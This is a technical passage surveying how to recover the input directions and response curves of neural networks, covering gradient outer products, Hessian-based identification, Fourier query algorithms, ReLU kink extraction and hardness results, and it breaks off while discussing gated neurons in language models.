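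A function with only two nonzero eigenvalues depends only on two weighted sums of the inputs, so it can be plotted as a surface over them. It isn't necessarily a sum of ridge functions. With 50 inputs, exp(x₁)·sin(x₂) has only two nonzero eigenvalues, but no finite sum of ridge functions equals it.

In *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (2013), Constantine, Dow and Wang showed that each eigenvalue is the average squared slope of the function along its eigenvector. They also proved that the best approximation to the function that uses only the leading weighted sums has a mean squared error of at most a constant times the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. The constant depends on the distribution of the inputs and is 1 for independent standard normal inputs.

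### Two functions of two inputs

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables and the network computes (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)². Write z for the weighted sum, which also has variance 1. The gradient is 2z·(0.6, 0.8), so

$$C = 4\,E[z^2]\begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.44 & 1.92\\ 1.92 & 2.56\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 4 and 0, and the leading eigenvector is (0.6, 0.8). The summary plot is a parabola with no scatter, and it shows all of the function's variation.

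Now suppose the network computes x₁x₂. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁), so C is the identity matrix, with entries E[x₂²] = E[x₁²] = 1 and E[x₁x₂] = 0. Both eigenvalues are 1 and every vector is an eigenvector, so C doesn't single out any direction. The pair of eigenvectors a computer returns will depend on rounding and on the sample. If it returns the axes, the dots in the plot against x₁ fan out around a flat line, and the curve explains none of the variance. The curve explains half the variance if the computer returns the diagonals, because the plot against x₁ + x₂ is then a parabola with scatter below it.

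In this case the method correctly finds that the function uses both dimensions, but it says nothing about how to divide them. The product is a special case, because it has no unique division anyway. But the method can also miss directions that are unique. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), with inputs spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1. A network with two neurons computes it exactly, one neuron for each input. Its gradient outer product is

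$$C = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4, and the eigenvectors are the diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Mistaking these for the network's directions would suggest that it mixes its inputs, although it is an additive model. Eigenvectors of C are always at right angles and sorted by average slope, but a network's own directions need not be either. The method finds the subspace that the network uses, but more information is needed to find the separate directions within it.

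### Where the method came from

Statisticians first looked for such subspaces in data, where nobody can compute a gradient. Ker-Chau Li introduced *sliced inverse regression* in 1991. It standardizes the inputs, sorts the observations by their response and cuts them into slices. Then it averages the inputs within each slice and finds the directions in which these averages vary most. If the response rises with w·x, the averages move along w from slice to slice. (This relies on inputs with a roughly elliptical distribution, such as the normal.)

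Slicing fails on the parabola above. Each slice contains as many points with the weighted sum z as with −z, so all the averages are near zero. Li's next method, *principal Hessian directions* (1992), averages second derivatives, which an analyst can estimate from data if the distribution of the inputs is known. For the parabola, the average is the matrix 2wwᵀ, which reveals w. But this method fails on a cubic curve with symmetric inputs, because the curve bends down on one side and up on the other and its second derivatives average to zero.

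The gradient outer product finds the direction in both cases, because it squares the slopes before averaging them. But estimating gradients from data is about as hard as the original regression problem. Gradients are much easier to get when the function is a computer program, so engineers took up the method to study simulations. They call it *active subspaces*, a name that *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* (2014) traces to a 2010 thesis by Russi. Some programs don't supply gradients, so *Exploiting Active Subspaces to Quantify Uncertainty in the Numerical Simulation* (2014) had to go back to the statisticians' methods to study the HyShot II scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in a supersonic airflow.

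Recovering directions from gradients is easier for a trained network than for most simulations. However, the gradients are those of the function the network has learned, so they describe the data only as well as the network does.

### The choice of inputs changes the answer

C is an average, so it depends on which inputs we average over. The product x₁x₂ shows how much difference this can make:

| Distribution of the inputs | Eigenvalues | Leading direction |
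|---|---|---|
| Independent, mean 0, variance 1 | 1 and 1 | none |
| The same, but with correlation 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | x₁ + x₂ |
| Independent, but x₁ has mean 3 | 10 and 1 | x₂ |

The last row makes sense because the product is roughly 3x₂ when x₁ is near 3. All three rows describe the same function, so an analyst who reports an active subspace should also report the inputs used to compute it.

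Ji, Ren and Law (2019), in *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Network Using Active Subspace*, saw the same effect in a convolutional network they trained on the MNIST digits to a test accuracy of 98.86%. They added random noise to the 784 pixels of individual test images and studied how the score for the original label changed, using 667 gradients per image. For the image they plotted, one direction was enough when the noise had a standard deviation of 20 or 30 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255), and the summary plot was a nearly straight line. At a standard deviation of 50, the eigenvalues indicated two directions, and the scatter around the single curve became significant.

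These plots describe the network near one image. Almost any smooth function looks like a ridge function in a small enough neighborhood, because it is nearly linear there. So the result helps predict the effect of noise, as Ji and colleagues wanted, but it doesn't mean the network uses one weighted sum to recognize digits in general.

Sampling inputs from the real data avoids that problem, but training does little to determine the slopes in any directions where the data don't vary, and C gives those slopes full weight. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data. The functions x₁ and 6x₁ − 5x₂ then make identical predictions on all of it, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (6, −5). One remedy is to project the gradients onto the directions in which the data vary.

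### When the eigenvalues decay slowly

The usual advice is to find the largest gap between successive eigenvalues and keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues lie above it. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) gives a practical reason for this: a large gap allows the subspace to be estimated accurately from a sample of gradients. It also notes that not every function has an active subspace.

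Without a gap in the eigenvalues, one or two summary plots will usually show a lot of scatter, and the eigenvectors may change noticeably from one sample to the next. Slow decay means that no small subspace is enough, but the function can still be a readable sum of curves. For example, for x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀² with independent standard normal inputs, C is 4 times the identity, so all ten eigenvalues are equal and any single summary plot leaves at least nine tenths of the variance unexplained. Yet this function is an additive model with ten parabolas, each of which depends on one input and so needs only one bar in a chart of its weights.

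Large eigenvalues can also mislead, because they measure slope rather than variance. Take x₁ + 0.1 sin(20x₂), again with standard normal inputs. The sine term has a variance of only 0.005 but an average squared slope of 2, while both are 1 for x₁. The leading eigenvector therefore points along x₂, even though the plot against x₂ is nearly all scatter and the plot against x₁ is nearly a perfect line. The bound of Constantine and colleagues still holds, since it guarantees a tight plot when the discarded eigenvalues are small but allows one when they are large. It is safer to draw summary plots for several eigenvectors and compare their scatter than to rely on the order of the eigenvalues.

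### Separating the directions with second derivatives

The Hessian H(x), the matrix of second derivatives, contains the missing information. For a sum of ridge functions, it is a linear combination of the matrices wₖwₖᵀ, as in the argument for Yuan's theorem, and only the coefficients depend on x. Each wₖwₖᵀ has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector, here wₖ. Given Hessians from several points, we can therefore look for linear combinations of them in which only one wₖwₖᵀ is left.

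For example, take f(x) = x₁³ + (x₁ + x₂)³, which has the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). These are 45 degrees apart, so they can't both be eigenvectors of C. Averaging the Hessians doesn't help either, because with symmetric inputs the average is zero. But two separate Hessians are enough:

$$H(1,1)=\begin{pmatrix}18&12\\12&12\end{pmatrix},\qquad H(2,-1)=\begin{pmatrix}18&6\\6&6\end{pmatrix}$$

Subtracting multiples of the second from the first gives

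$$H(1,1)-2H(2,-1)=\begin{pmatrix}-18&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad H(1,1)-\tfrac12H(2,-1)=\begin{pmatrix}9&9\\9&9\end{pmatrix}$$

Both results have rank one, the first with direction (1, 0) and the second with direction (1, 1). Apart from rescaling, no other combination of the two Hessians has rank one, so (1, 0) and (1, 1) must be the network's directions.

Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies (2018), in *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples*, turned this idea into a complete method for networks with no more directions than inputs:

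1. Use gradients to find the span of the directions, and restrict the problem to it. With 3 directions and 50 inputs, this leaves 3 dimensions.
2. Compute Hessians at many points, and find the space of matrices that they span.
3. Search that space for matrices of rank one. Among matrices whose squared entries add up to 1, these have the largest possible leading singular value, so the search can climb toward them from random starting points.
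4. Read off the curves. For each direction, find a line along which only that one weighted sum changes, and record the output along it.

In the example, the line for (1, 0) runs along (1, −1), because x₁ + x₂ stays at zero there. The output along this line is t³, the first curve.

Fornasier and colleagues tested the search on random networks with 20 tanh neurons and 20 inputs. About 20 Hessians were enough to recover all 20 directions with high probability, even when the directions were far from perpendicular. They prefer a whole space of Hessians to the single average in Li's method because decomposing one matrix can be unstable, and an analyst can't do much about it when that happens.

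Second derivatives can separate more directions than there are inputs. Gradients alone can't do this, because the directions usually span the whole space. In *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases*, Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2022) recovered 1,000 tanh neurons from a network with 50 inputs. Finding the weights took at most 112 seconds, whereas training a second network to imitate the first in the ordinary way did not recover them in 50 minutes with any of the settings they tried. The limit for this approach is about half the square of the number of inputs, or roughly 1,225 neurons here. Beyond that, the matrices wₖwₖᵀ fill the space of all symmetric matrices, so having rank one no longer distinguishes the right matrices from the others.

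These were favorable tests. The directions were random, so few of them were close together, the outputs were free of noise, and the researchers knew the activation function and the number of neurons. In other situations the method can fail for several reasons:

- **Straight lines** have no second derivative, so their directions don't appear in the Hessian at all.
- **Parabolas** have a constant second derivative, so for a function like x₁x₂ further points add nothing.
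- **Hinges** such as max(0, t) have a second derivative of zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Ji and colleagues avoided this by training their network with a smooth version of the hinge. Other methods use chosen inputs instead of second derivatives, such as the algorithm of Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*.
- **Small errors** grow when we estimate second derivatives from differences between outputs. With a step of 0.001, the calculation divides by 0.001², so an error of one millionth in an output becomes an error of about 1 in the second derivative.

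A second hidden layer causes a more basic problem. The Hessian then also contains products of different first-layer directions, so it is no longer a combination of fixed rank-one matrices, as *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2019) explains. Only "entangled weights" remain, which are mixtures of the first-layer directions that change with x. *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* (2021) deals with this by taking all the Hessians near a single point, where the mixtures barely change. The directions it finds therefore describe the network only locally, much like the plots of noise around one image.

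### Do networks store these directions in their weights?

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposes that C, used so far to examine a finished network, also describes how networks learn. Let W be the weight matrix of the first layer, with one row per neuron. WᵀW shows which directions of the input the layer amplifies. The paper's *neural feature ansatz* states that after training WᵀW is proportional to the gradient outer product C, so the first layer amplifies the directions that change the output most. The paper makes the same claim about every later layer, using gradients with respect to that layer's inputs.

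In networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 classification tasks with tabular data, the median correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. On four tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation in the first layer was above 0.97.

For photographs, the diagonal entries of C can be shown as an image instead of a bar chart, with brighter pixels where the output responds more strongly. For a network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, the brightest pixels were around the eyes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues checked this by editing the test photographs. Giving everyone the same lips lowered accuracy by 3.66 points, while giving everyone the same eyes lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance. The network had probably learned to detect makeup in general. This is good evidence that C can reveal a misleading feature in a trained network, and it doesn't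 depend on the ansatz being true. However, the image shows only which pixels affect the output and has no curve to show how the output varies with what is in them.

The ansatz holds exactly in some simple cases. Tansley and colleagues proved that in a network of L linear layers, WᵀW equals C raised to the power 1/L throughout training if the layers start out balanced in size. But their two-hinge function is a counterexample for nonlinear networks, because its WᵀW is the identity matrix and no power of C is proportional to the identity.

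That example also shows that a high correlation can mean little. The entries of WᵀW are 1, 0, 0, 1 and those of C are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5. Their correlation is exactly 1, although C has its larger eigenvalue along the direction (1, 1) and the eigenvalues of WᵀW are equal. Such a coincidence is much more likely in a matrix this small than in the large matrices of the experiments, but a correlation of 0.85 is still weak evidence that two matrices have the same eigenvectors.

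*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) derives an alternative from first principles. It applies to networks trained with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights throughout training. When training converges, the effects of the penalty and the data on the weights must balance. This condition gives a formula for WᵀW in any layer that multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix. The formula uses gradients of the training loss instead of gradients of the output.

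### Why training finds some directions before others

Much of the theory assumes that the true function depends on a few weighted sums, combined in any way. Statisticians call this a *multi-index model*, and an additive index model with few directions is a special case. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) points out that classical methods often assume this structure, whereas the aim for networks is to explain when training finds it without having it built in.

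How hard it is to find the direction depends on the shape of the curve. With 100 standard normal inputs, a neuron with random weights has an overlap of about 0.1 with the true direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the curve has an overall upward or downward trend, training pulls the neuron toward the true direction at full strength from the start. For a parabola, the pull is proportional to the overlap, so it starts at about a tenth of that strength. For z³ − 3z, which has neither a trend nor an overall bend, the pull is proportional to the squared overlap and starts at about a hundredth. These three kinds of curve have *information exponents* of 1, 2 and 3, respectively. With a higher exponent, training needs more data to find the direction.

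When a function depends on several directions, training may find an easy one first and use it to find the others. The *leap exponent* measures the difficulty of the hardest step in this sequence. In max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), the overall trend runs along x₁ + x₂, so training can find that direction in an easy first step. The difference x₁ − x₂ affects only how the function bends, so finding it takes a second step with exponent 2. If training stopped early, the network might therefore have learned only the sum, and its summary plot would show a single curve along a mixture of two inputs that the true function treats separately.

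This theory is far from covering ordinary networks. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies a target with this same pattern, a leap of 2 with an easier part inside it, and notes that earlier work had not fully described how even two hinge neurons learn. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) predicts how much data gradient descent needs to start finding the directions, and compares the predictions with experiments. In its simplest experiment, the true curve is a parabola, the network has one neuron, and success means a correlation above 1/2 with the true direction. A correlation of 1/2 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so this is a loose standard for anyone who wants to interpret the bars.

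A model can also find the right directions well before it predicts accurately. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, proved this for kernel ridge regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. One of their test functions is

$$h(z) = z + \frac{z^4-6z^2+3}{\sqrt{24}}, \qquad z = w\cdot x$$

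For standard normal z, the straight line and the quartic part each account for half the variance. With d inputs, learning the quartic part takes on the order of d⁴ observations, or 100 million for d = 100. But w can be recovered from the line alone, which in theory takes only somewhat more than d observations. With d^1.5 observations, or 1,000 for d = 100, the model's predictions would leave about half the variance unexplained, but the leading eigenvector of its gradient outer product would be close to w.

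The theorem assumes that d is large, the function is a polynomial and each input is −1 or 1. It also requires the easy part of the function to involve all the directions. In experiments with 100 inputs, the angle between the estimated and true subspaces became small while the test error was still relatively large, as the theorem predicts. Zhu and colleagues then used *recursive feature machines*, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues had introduced. These compute C from the fitted model, stretch the inputs along C's leading eigenvectors, refit the model and repeat. Within five rounds, both the angle and the error had fallen substantially.

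In the larger simulation of Peng and colleagues, by contrast, the predictions were good but the directions were mostly wrong, so prediction error is a poor guide to whether the directions are right. An analyst with a mediocre model can still try its leading eigenvectors, but should plot the observed responses against them instead of the model's outputs. In the example above, the model's outputs would show little more than the straight line, and the quartic would be visible only in the data.

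## Recovering directions and curves by querying the network

Methods based on second derivatives fail for hinges, and for networks with more directions than about half the square of the number of inputs. In December 2025, Liu proved that neither limit is fundamental. The proof gives an algorithm that needs only the network's outputs at inputs the analyst chooses.

The analyst can submit any input x and gets back a number within ε of f(x), where f is a sum of K ridge functions whose directions have length 1. Each curve can have a different shape, and K can be larger than the dimension d of x. The task is to find all the directions and curves.

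### Waves on a line

The Fourier transform writes a function as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency vector that points in the direction the wave runs and is longer when the wave oscillates faster. All the waves of a ridge function run along its direction w, as in the proof of Eldan and Shamir, so its frequency vectors lie on a single line through the origin. Liu uses this to find directions.

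Take a function of two inputs with three directions:

$$f(x) = \sin(5x_1) + \sin(5x_2) + \sin(3x_1+4x_2)$$

Its frequency vectors are (5, 0), (0, 5), (3, 4) and their negatives, which makes six points on three lines. Dividing (3, 4) by its length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the other two directions are the axes. (A sine has only one frequency. Most curves have a whole range of them, spread out along the line.)

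The gradient outer product can't do this. For standard normal inputs, its eigenvectors are almost exactly (0.6, 0.8), which happens to be one of the three directions, and (0.8, −0.6), which is not. With two inputs, it also never has more than two eigenvectors.

Many ridge functions don't fade at large distances, so their Fourier integrals don't converge. Liu therefore multiplies f by a wide bell curve, exp(−|x|²/2ℓ²), which blurs each line into a tube. For a single ridge function g(w·x), the transform at the frequency y becomes

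$$\widehat{f^{(\ell)}}(y) = \ell^{\,d-1}\;\widehat{g^{(\ell)}}(w\cdot y)\;e^{-\ell^2 s^2/2}$$

where s is the distance from y to the line and the superscript (ℓ) marks a function multiplied by the bell curve. The last factor is close to zero unless s is at most a few times 1/ℓ, so a larger ℓ gives a thinner tube.

### Measuring waves with pairs of queries

To find the tubes, the analyst needs to measure how much of the function's *Fourier mass*, the squared size of its transform, lies near a given frequency. The analyst can do this by querying pairs of points. Suppose f is sin(5x₁), and the analyst queries many pairs that are a distance δ apart in x₁. The product of the two outputs averages ½cos(5δ), which oscillates with δ at the same frequency as f does with x₁. Multiplying this average by cos(cδ) and averaging over many values of δ gives about 1/4 if c is 5, and about 0 if c is far from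 both 5 and −5.

For the function with three sines, the average product for pairs that differ only in x₁ is

$$\tfrac12\cos(5\delta) + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos(3\delta)$$

The constant comes from sin(5x₂), which doesn't change with x₁. The frequency vectors therefore have first coordinates of 0, ±3 and ±5. To find the second coordinate of the vector that starts with 3, the analyst tests candidates (3, c) using pairs that differ in both inputs. Only c = 4 gives a result well above zero. With 10,000 pairs, the random error in each test would be about 0.01, compared with a signal of 0.25.

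With many inputs, nobody can test every point on a grid. If there are 50 inputs and 100 possible values for each coordinate, the grid has 100⁵⁰ points. Liu's search fixes one coordinate at a time, an idea taken from an algorithm by Goldreich and Levin for functions of bits:

1. Choose a random set of perpendicular axes.
2. Try every pair of values for the first two coordinates, except those near zero, where all the lines meet.
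3. For each pair, test the possible values of the third coordinate and keep one only if there is mass in that slice of the space. Continue in the same way with the remaining coordinates.
4. Rescale each complete frequency vector to length 1, which gives a direction.
5. Estimate the Fourier transform at closely spaced points along each line, and convert it back into a curve.

The random axes keep the number of candidates small. On badly chosen axes, two lines could share their first two coordinates and be mistaken for one. This almost never happens on random axes, so each starting pair fits at most one line and leaves at most one value for each later coordinate. In the example with 50 inputs, there are 10,000 starting pairs and at most 48 × 100 tests for each, or at most 48 million tests in total.

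### What the theorem guarantees

Liu assumes that no curve is steeper than some limit L and that the sine of the angle between any two directions is at least γ. Otherwise, two curves with nearly the same direction could almost cancel each other. The outputs must also be within ε of f at every input, not just on average.

The analyst chooses an accuracy ε′ and a radius R. If ε is small enough, then with high probability the algorithm returns a sum of ridge functions that is within ε′ of f wherever |x| ≤ R. The radius is needed because finitely many queries can't determine a function everywhere. Each direction the algorithm returns is within ε′ of a true one, up to sign. It finds the direction of every curve that differs from all straight lines by at least ε′ somewhere between −R and R. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, K, L, R, 1/γ and 1/ε′.

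The algorithm misses the direction of any ridge function whose curve is a straight line, because a straight line contains only frequencies near zero, where all the tubes overlap. No other method could find these directions either, because linear ridge functions add up to a single linear function, which the algorithm can still recover.

Parabolas and cubics would cause similar trouble, but they get steeper without limit, so the assumption that slopes are bounded excludes them. This exclusion is necessary because the product x₁x₂ can be split into two parabolas in infinitely many ways. Liu proves that if a curve has bounded slopes and isn't nearly straight, some of its waves lie at least about 1/√ℓ from zero. Ignoring constants, ℓ = 10,000 gives tubes 0.0001 wide and waves 0.01 from zero. At that distance, two lines that meet at 10 degrees are 0.0017 apart, or 17 times the width of a tube.

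In practice, many learned curves are parabolas only within the range of the data. For example, the xNNs of Vaughan and colleagues learned parabolas with tanh subnetworks, whose output levels off far from the data. Two such networks could split a product differently and still agree almost exactly on the data. They would differ outside that range, and Liu's algorithm would recover each network's own split.

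However, the algorithm can do this only by querying inputs far outside the region of interest. With R = 1, L = 1 and an accuracy of 0.1, the proof requires ℓ to be at least 400, so typical queries have coordinates in the hundreds. The recovered directions describe the network, but they may depend on how it behaves on inputs that would never occur.

### Identifying features in superposition

Researchers who study language models often assume that a model represents each concept, or *feature*, as a direction in its activation space. A model may represent many more features than this space has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. The directions then have to overlap, which is widely thought to make the features harder to tell apart. Liu finds the theorem encouraging because the features in a sum of ridge functions are identifiable even in superposition, provided that the responses to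 them are nonlinear.

If the slopes are bounded, that is right about the directions, but the curves can still be ambiguous. When there are more directions than dimensions, they can't be linearly independent, so it is possible to add straight lines to the curves without changing their sum, as in the earlier example with curves in x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂. If those curves are hinges, this can turn max(0, x₁), which stays flat and then rises, into max(0, −x₁), which falls and then stays flat. Bounded curves such as tanh don't have this problem, because adding a sloping line would make them unbounded.

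A bigger limitation is that the theorem applies only if the model is close to a sum of ridge functions in a space the analyst already knows, such as the raw inputs or the activations of a particular layer. Deep networks generally don't have this form. Also, superposition usually describes how a layer stores features, while the theorem is about how an output responds to them. If the output depends only linearly on a stored feature, the theorem doesn't identify that feature's direction.

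An analyst could run the algorithm anyway and compare the reconstruction with the network on new inputs. A large error would suggest that the network isn't close to a sum of the assumed form. A small error would be weaker evidence that the directions are the model's own features. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) repeats a survey's warning that reconstructing activations accurately doesn't establish which features a model has or whether it uses them. It also notes that several mechanisms could explain a layer with far fewer dimensions than features, so counting dimensions doesn't show that the layer computes in superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), in its review of the field, raises the more basic question of whether superposition is a true description of trained models or just a useful one.

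### Finding hinges by their kinks

Earlier query methods make stronger assumptions about the curves. For a single smooth ridge function, a small step from the origin along each axis changes the output in proportion to the weight on that axis. *Entropy and sampling numbers of classes of ridge functions* (2013) analyzes a method that recovers the direction from these changes, which fails if the curve is flat at the origin.

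For networks of hinges, usually called ReLU networks, the methods look for kinks. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) describes the procedure for one hidden layer:

1. Follow a random straight line through the input space. The output along it consists of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off.
2. Locate each kink with a refined version of binary search.
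3. Measure how the slopes change at the kink, which gives the neuron's weights up to scale and sign.
4. Once all the neurons are known, find the output weights by least squares.

For example, max(0, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 0.3) has a kink at x₁ = 0.5 on the x₁ axis. The gradient jumps there from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), which is the ridge function's direction.

A hinge facing the other way would produce the same jump, from (−0.6, −0.8) to (0, 0), so the jump doesn't show which way the hinge faces. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, resolve this with the identity t = max(0, t) − max(0, −t). A hinge facing the wrong way differs from the correct one by only a linear function, so one linear term can correct all the wrong hinges.

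Their algorithm exactly reproduces the function of almost any network with one hidden layer, however wide. For a network with r neurons and d inputs, it needs on the order of rd + r·log(1/δ) queries, where δ is smaller when the kinks are harder to separate. With 1,000 neurons and 50 inputs, rd is 50,000.

Binary search can fail on unusual networks. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give the example

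$$\max(0,x-a)+\max(0,x-a-\delta)-\max(0,2x-2a-\delta)$$

which is zero except for a bump of width δ and height δ/2. The search compares the slopes at the ends and the middle of an interval. They are all zero unless one of these points happens to hit the bump, so the search can't tell which half contains it. Finding the bump takes on the order of 1/δ queries by any method.

Their own algorithm was the first to approximate every one-hidden-layer ReLU network in polynomial time. It may replace a cluster of similar neurons with a few representatives, so its plots may not show the network's actual neurons. In Liu's setting, the three hinges count as one curve because they share a direction. The algorithm can leave out the bump if its height is below the chosen error tolerance.

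Other researchers have taken query methods further:

- Daniely and Granot also recover some networks with two hidden layers, provided that the first is no wider than the number of inputs.
- *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) adapts the slope calculations to "leaky" hinges, which have a small slope instead of a flat side. It describes its experiments as "assisted" because they used privileged access to the network.
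- *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) uses kinks to recover parts of a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Unless the analyst knows roughly where the kinks are and how far apart, the number of queries depends on the model.
- *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) recovers networks with several layers in which every neuron raises its weighted sum to the same power.

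All these methods rely on a particular type of activation function. Liu's algorithm allows each curve to have its own shape, but it handles only one layer of curves.

Anyone who has the weights of a one-hidden-layer network can work out its hinges from them without querying it. Kink searches are mainly useful to someone who can see only a model's outputs, which is why much of this work comes from computer security. Liu's algorithm could also help an analyst who has the weights of a network with a more complicated layout, if that network happens to compute a sum of ridge functions.

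### Why random samples are not enough

Learning a network is much easier when the analyst can choose the inputs. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) shows that no polynomial-time method can learn every one-hidden-layer ReLU network from random, normally distributed inputs and slightly noisy outputs, assuming that a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is as hard as cryptographers believe. Under this assumption, it is hard even to predict the outputs slightly better than a constant would.

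Their hard case is a single ridge function whose curve repeats rapidly, at least 2√d times per unit of the weighted sum. With 100 inputs, that is 20 times. One curve and one bar chart would show the whole function, but the bars are hard to find. If the curve is a cosine and the analyst guesses a direction that is off by only 3 degrees, the correlation between the predictions and the true outputs is less than one billionth. A nearly correct direction therefore fits no better than a random one, so training cannot improve the guess step by step.

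The same problem is easy with queries. The analyst varies one input at a time and measures how fast the output oscillates, which gives the size of that input's weight. Varying two inputs together shows whether their weights have the same sign.

Learning from samples can be hard even without noise. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020) proves that gradient descent on the usual losses can't learn all networks with one hidden layer in polynomial time. *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2017) had already given an exponential lower bound for a broad class of methods that includes gradient descent. With two hidden layers, *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) rules out polynomial-time methods in general, under a different cryptographic assumption. These worst-case results show that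 some networks are hard to learn, but the networks people train on real data may be much easier.

The hardness result of Li and colleagues relies on an assumption about lattices in general, and that assumption still looks sound. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack, discovered by an internal Claude model, on encryption standards that use specially structured lattices. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a panel of cryptographers found no new attack for conventional computers and no quantum improvement against less structured lattices.

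### The cost of the general algorithm

Liu reports no experiments, and nobody appears to have published a test of the algorithm on a trained network. Liu also doesn't state the power of the polynomial, which could be anything from d² to d¹⁰⁰.

The proof gives enough detail to estimate roughly the precision and number of queries required. It bounds the error in a direction by C^(−0.1), where C = (ℓ²/d)^0.9. To get an error of 0.1, or about 6 degrees, C has to be 10¹⁰, which makes ℓ about 360,000 times √d. The proof then requires the network's outputs to be within about 10⁻⁶³ of an exact sum of ridge functions, and closer still as the number of inputs grows. At that precision, each measurement of Fourier mass takes more than 10¹²⁰ pairs of queries.

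Nobody could run this version, because it needs more precision than the roughly 16 digits that standard computer arithmetic keeps. Even kink searches, which need far less precision, can run into rounding errors (*Beyond Scalar Probes*, 2026). But Liu chose the parameters to make the proof work rather than to minimize queries, and a practical version might need far fewer. In the example with three sines, 10,000 pairs per measurement were enough, though that example is easy because each curve has all its mass at a single frequency. A hinge spreads its mass over many frequencies, and in a network with thousands of directions, each direction might have only a tiny share of the total.

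## What a curve shows inside deep networks and language models

In a deep network, a standard neuron i computes σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where x is the input to its own layer, not to the whole network. This is a ridge function of x, as in a network with one hidden layer. We already know its curve, and the weights give its direction, so we don't have to recover either. The open questions are what the weighted sum wᵢ·x measures and what later layers do with the neuron's output.

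### Unnamed inputs and later layers

The layers of a language model communicate through the *residual stream*, a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. Every layer reads this list and adds to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. A layer of standard neurons changes it from x to

$$x + \sum_i \sigma(w_i\cdot x + b_i)\,v_i$$

where vᵢ is a fixed output vector that belongs to neuron i. Apart from the leading x, this is an additive index model whose outputs are vectors. But the 4,096 inputs have no names, so a bar chart of wᵢ would be unreadable.

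Earlier neurons can help us interpret a later neuron's weighted sum. If an earlier neuron has the output vector v and the later neuron has the input weights w, each unit of the earlier neuron's activity changes that sum by w·v. We can plot these products as a bar chart with one bar per earlier neuron, and a bar is informative if we know what its neuron responds to. For a neuron in layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, the chart would have about 272,000 bars. It would also leave out attention, which moves information between words.

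Researchers more often collect the passages or images that activate a neuron most strongly, which shows what the neuron responds to but not how it affects the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both by measuring each neuron's *contribution*. In the simplest version, this is the neuron's activation times the slope of the output with respect to that activation. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a slope of −2 contributes −6, so a strongly active neuron can lower the output.

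Across 50,000 photographs, contributions in the image classifier ResNet-50 were concentrated in fewer channels (groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places) than activations were. Removing the 2% of channels most involved in recognizing black widow spiders greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on the others.

### Gates and normalization

Many current language models don't use standard neurons. According to Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, the default in large production models is SwiGLU, a layer of *gated* neurons that each multiply two projections of the input:

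$$a(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t)=\frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

SiLU(t) is close to zero for very negative t and close to t for large positive t. Suppose u·x is 2. The activation, SiLU(g·x) times u·x, is about 7.9 when g·x is 4. When g·x is −4, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is about −0.14.

When g·x is large and positive, the gate is open and the neuron computes roughly the product (g·x)(u·x), which can be written as a sum of two ridge functions. No finite sum of ridge functions equals the neuron exactly, because SiLU isn't a polynomial. Showing the neuron completely requires a heatmap over the two weighted sums, g·x and u·x. When g·x is large and u·x is negative, the neuron's activation can be strongly negative, and the neuron then adds its output vector with the sign reversed. Researchers therefore often interpret positive and negative activations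 separately, as the neuron's two *poles*.

Normalization breaks the form in another way. Before each layer, Llama divides the residual stream by its root-mean-square size, so a neuron receives

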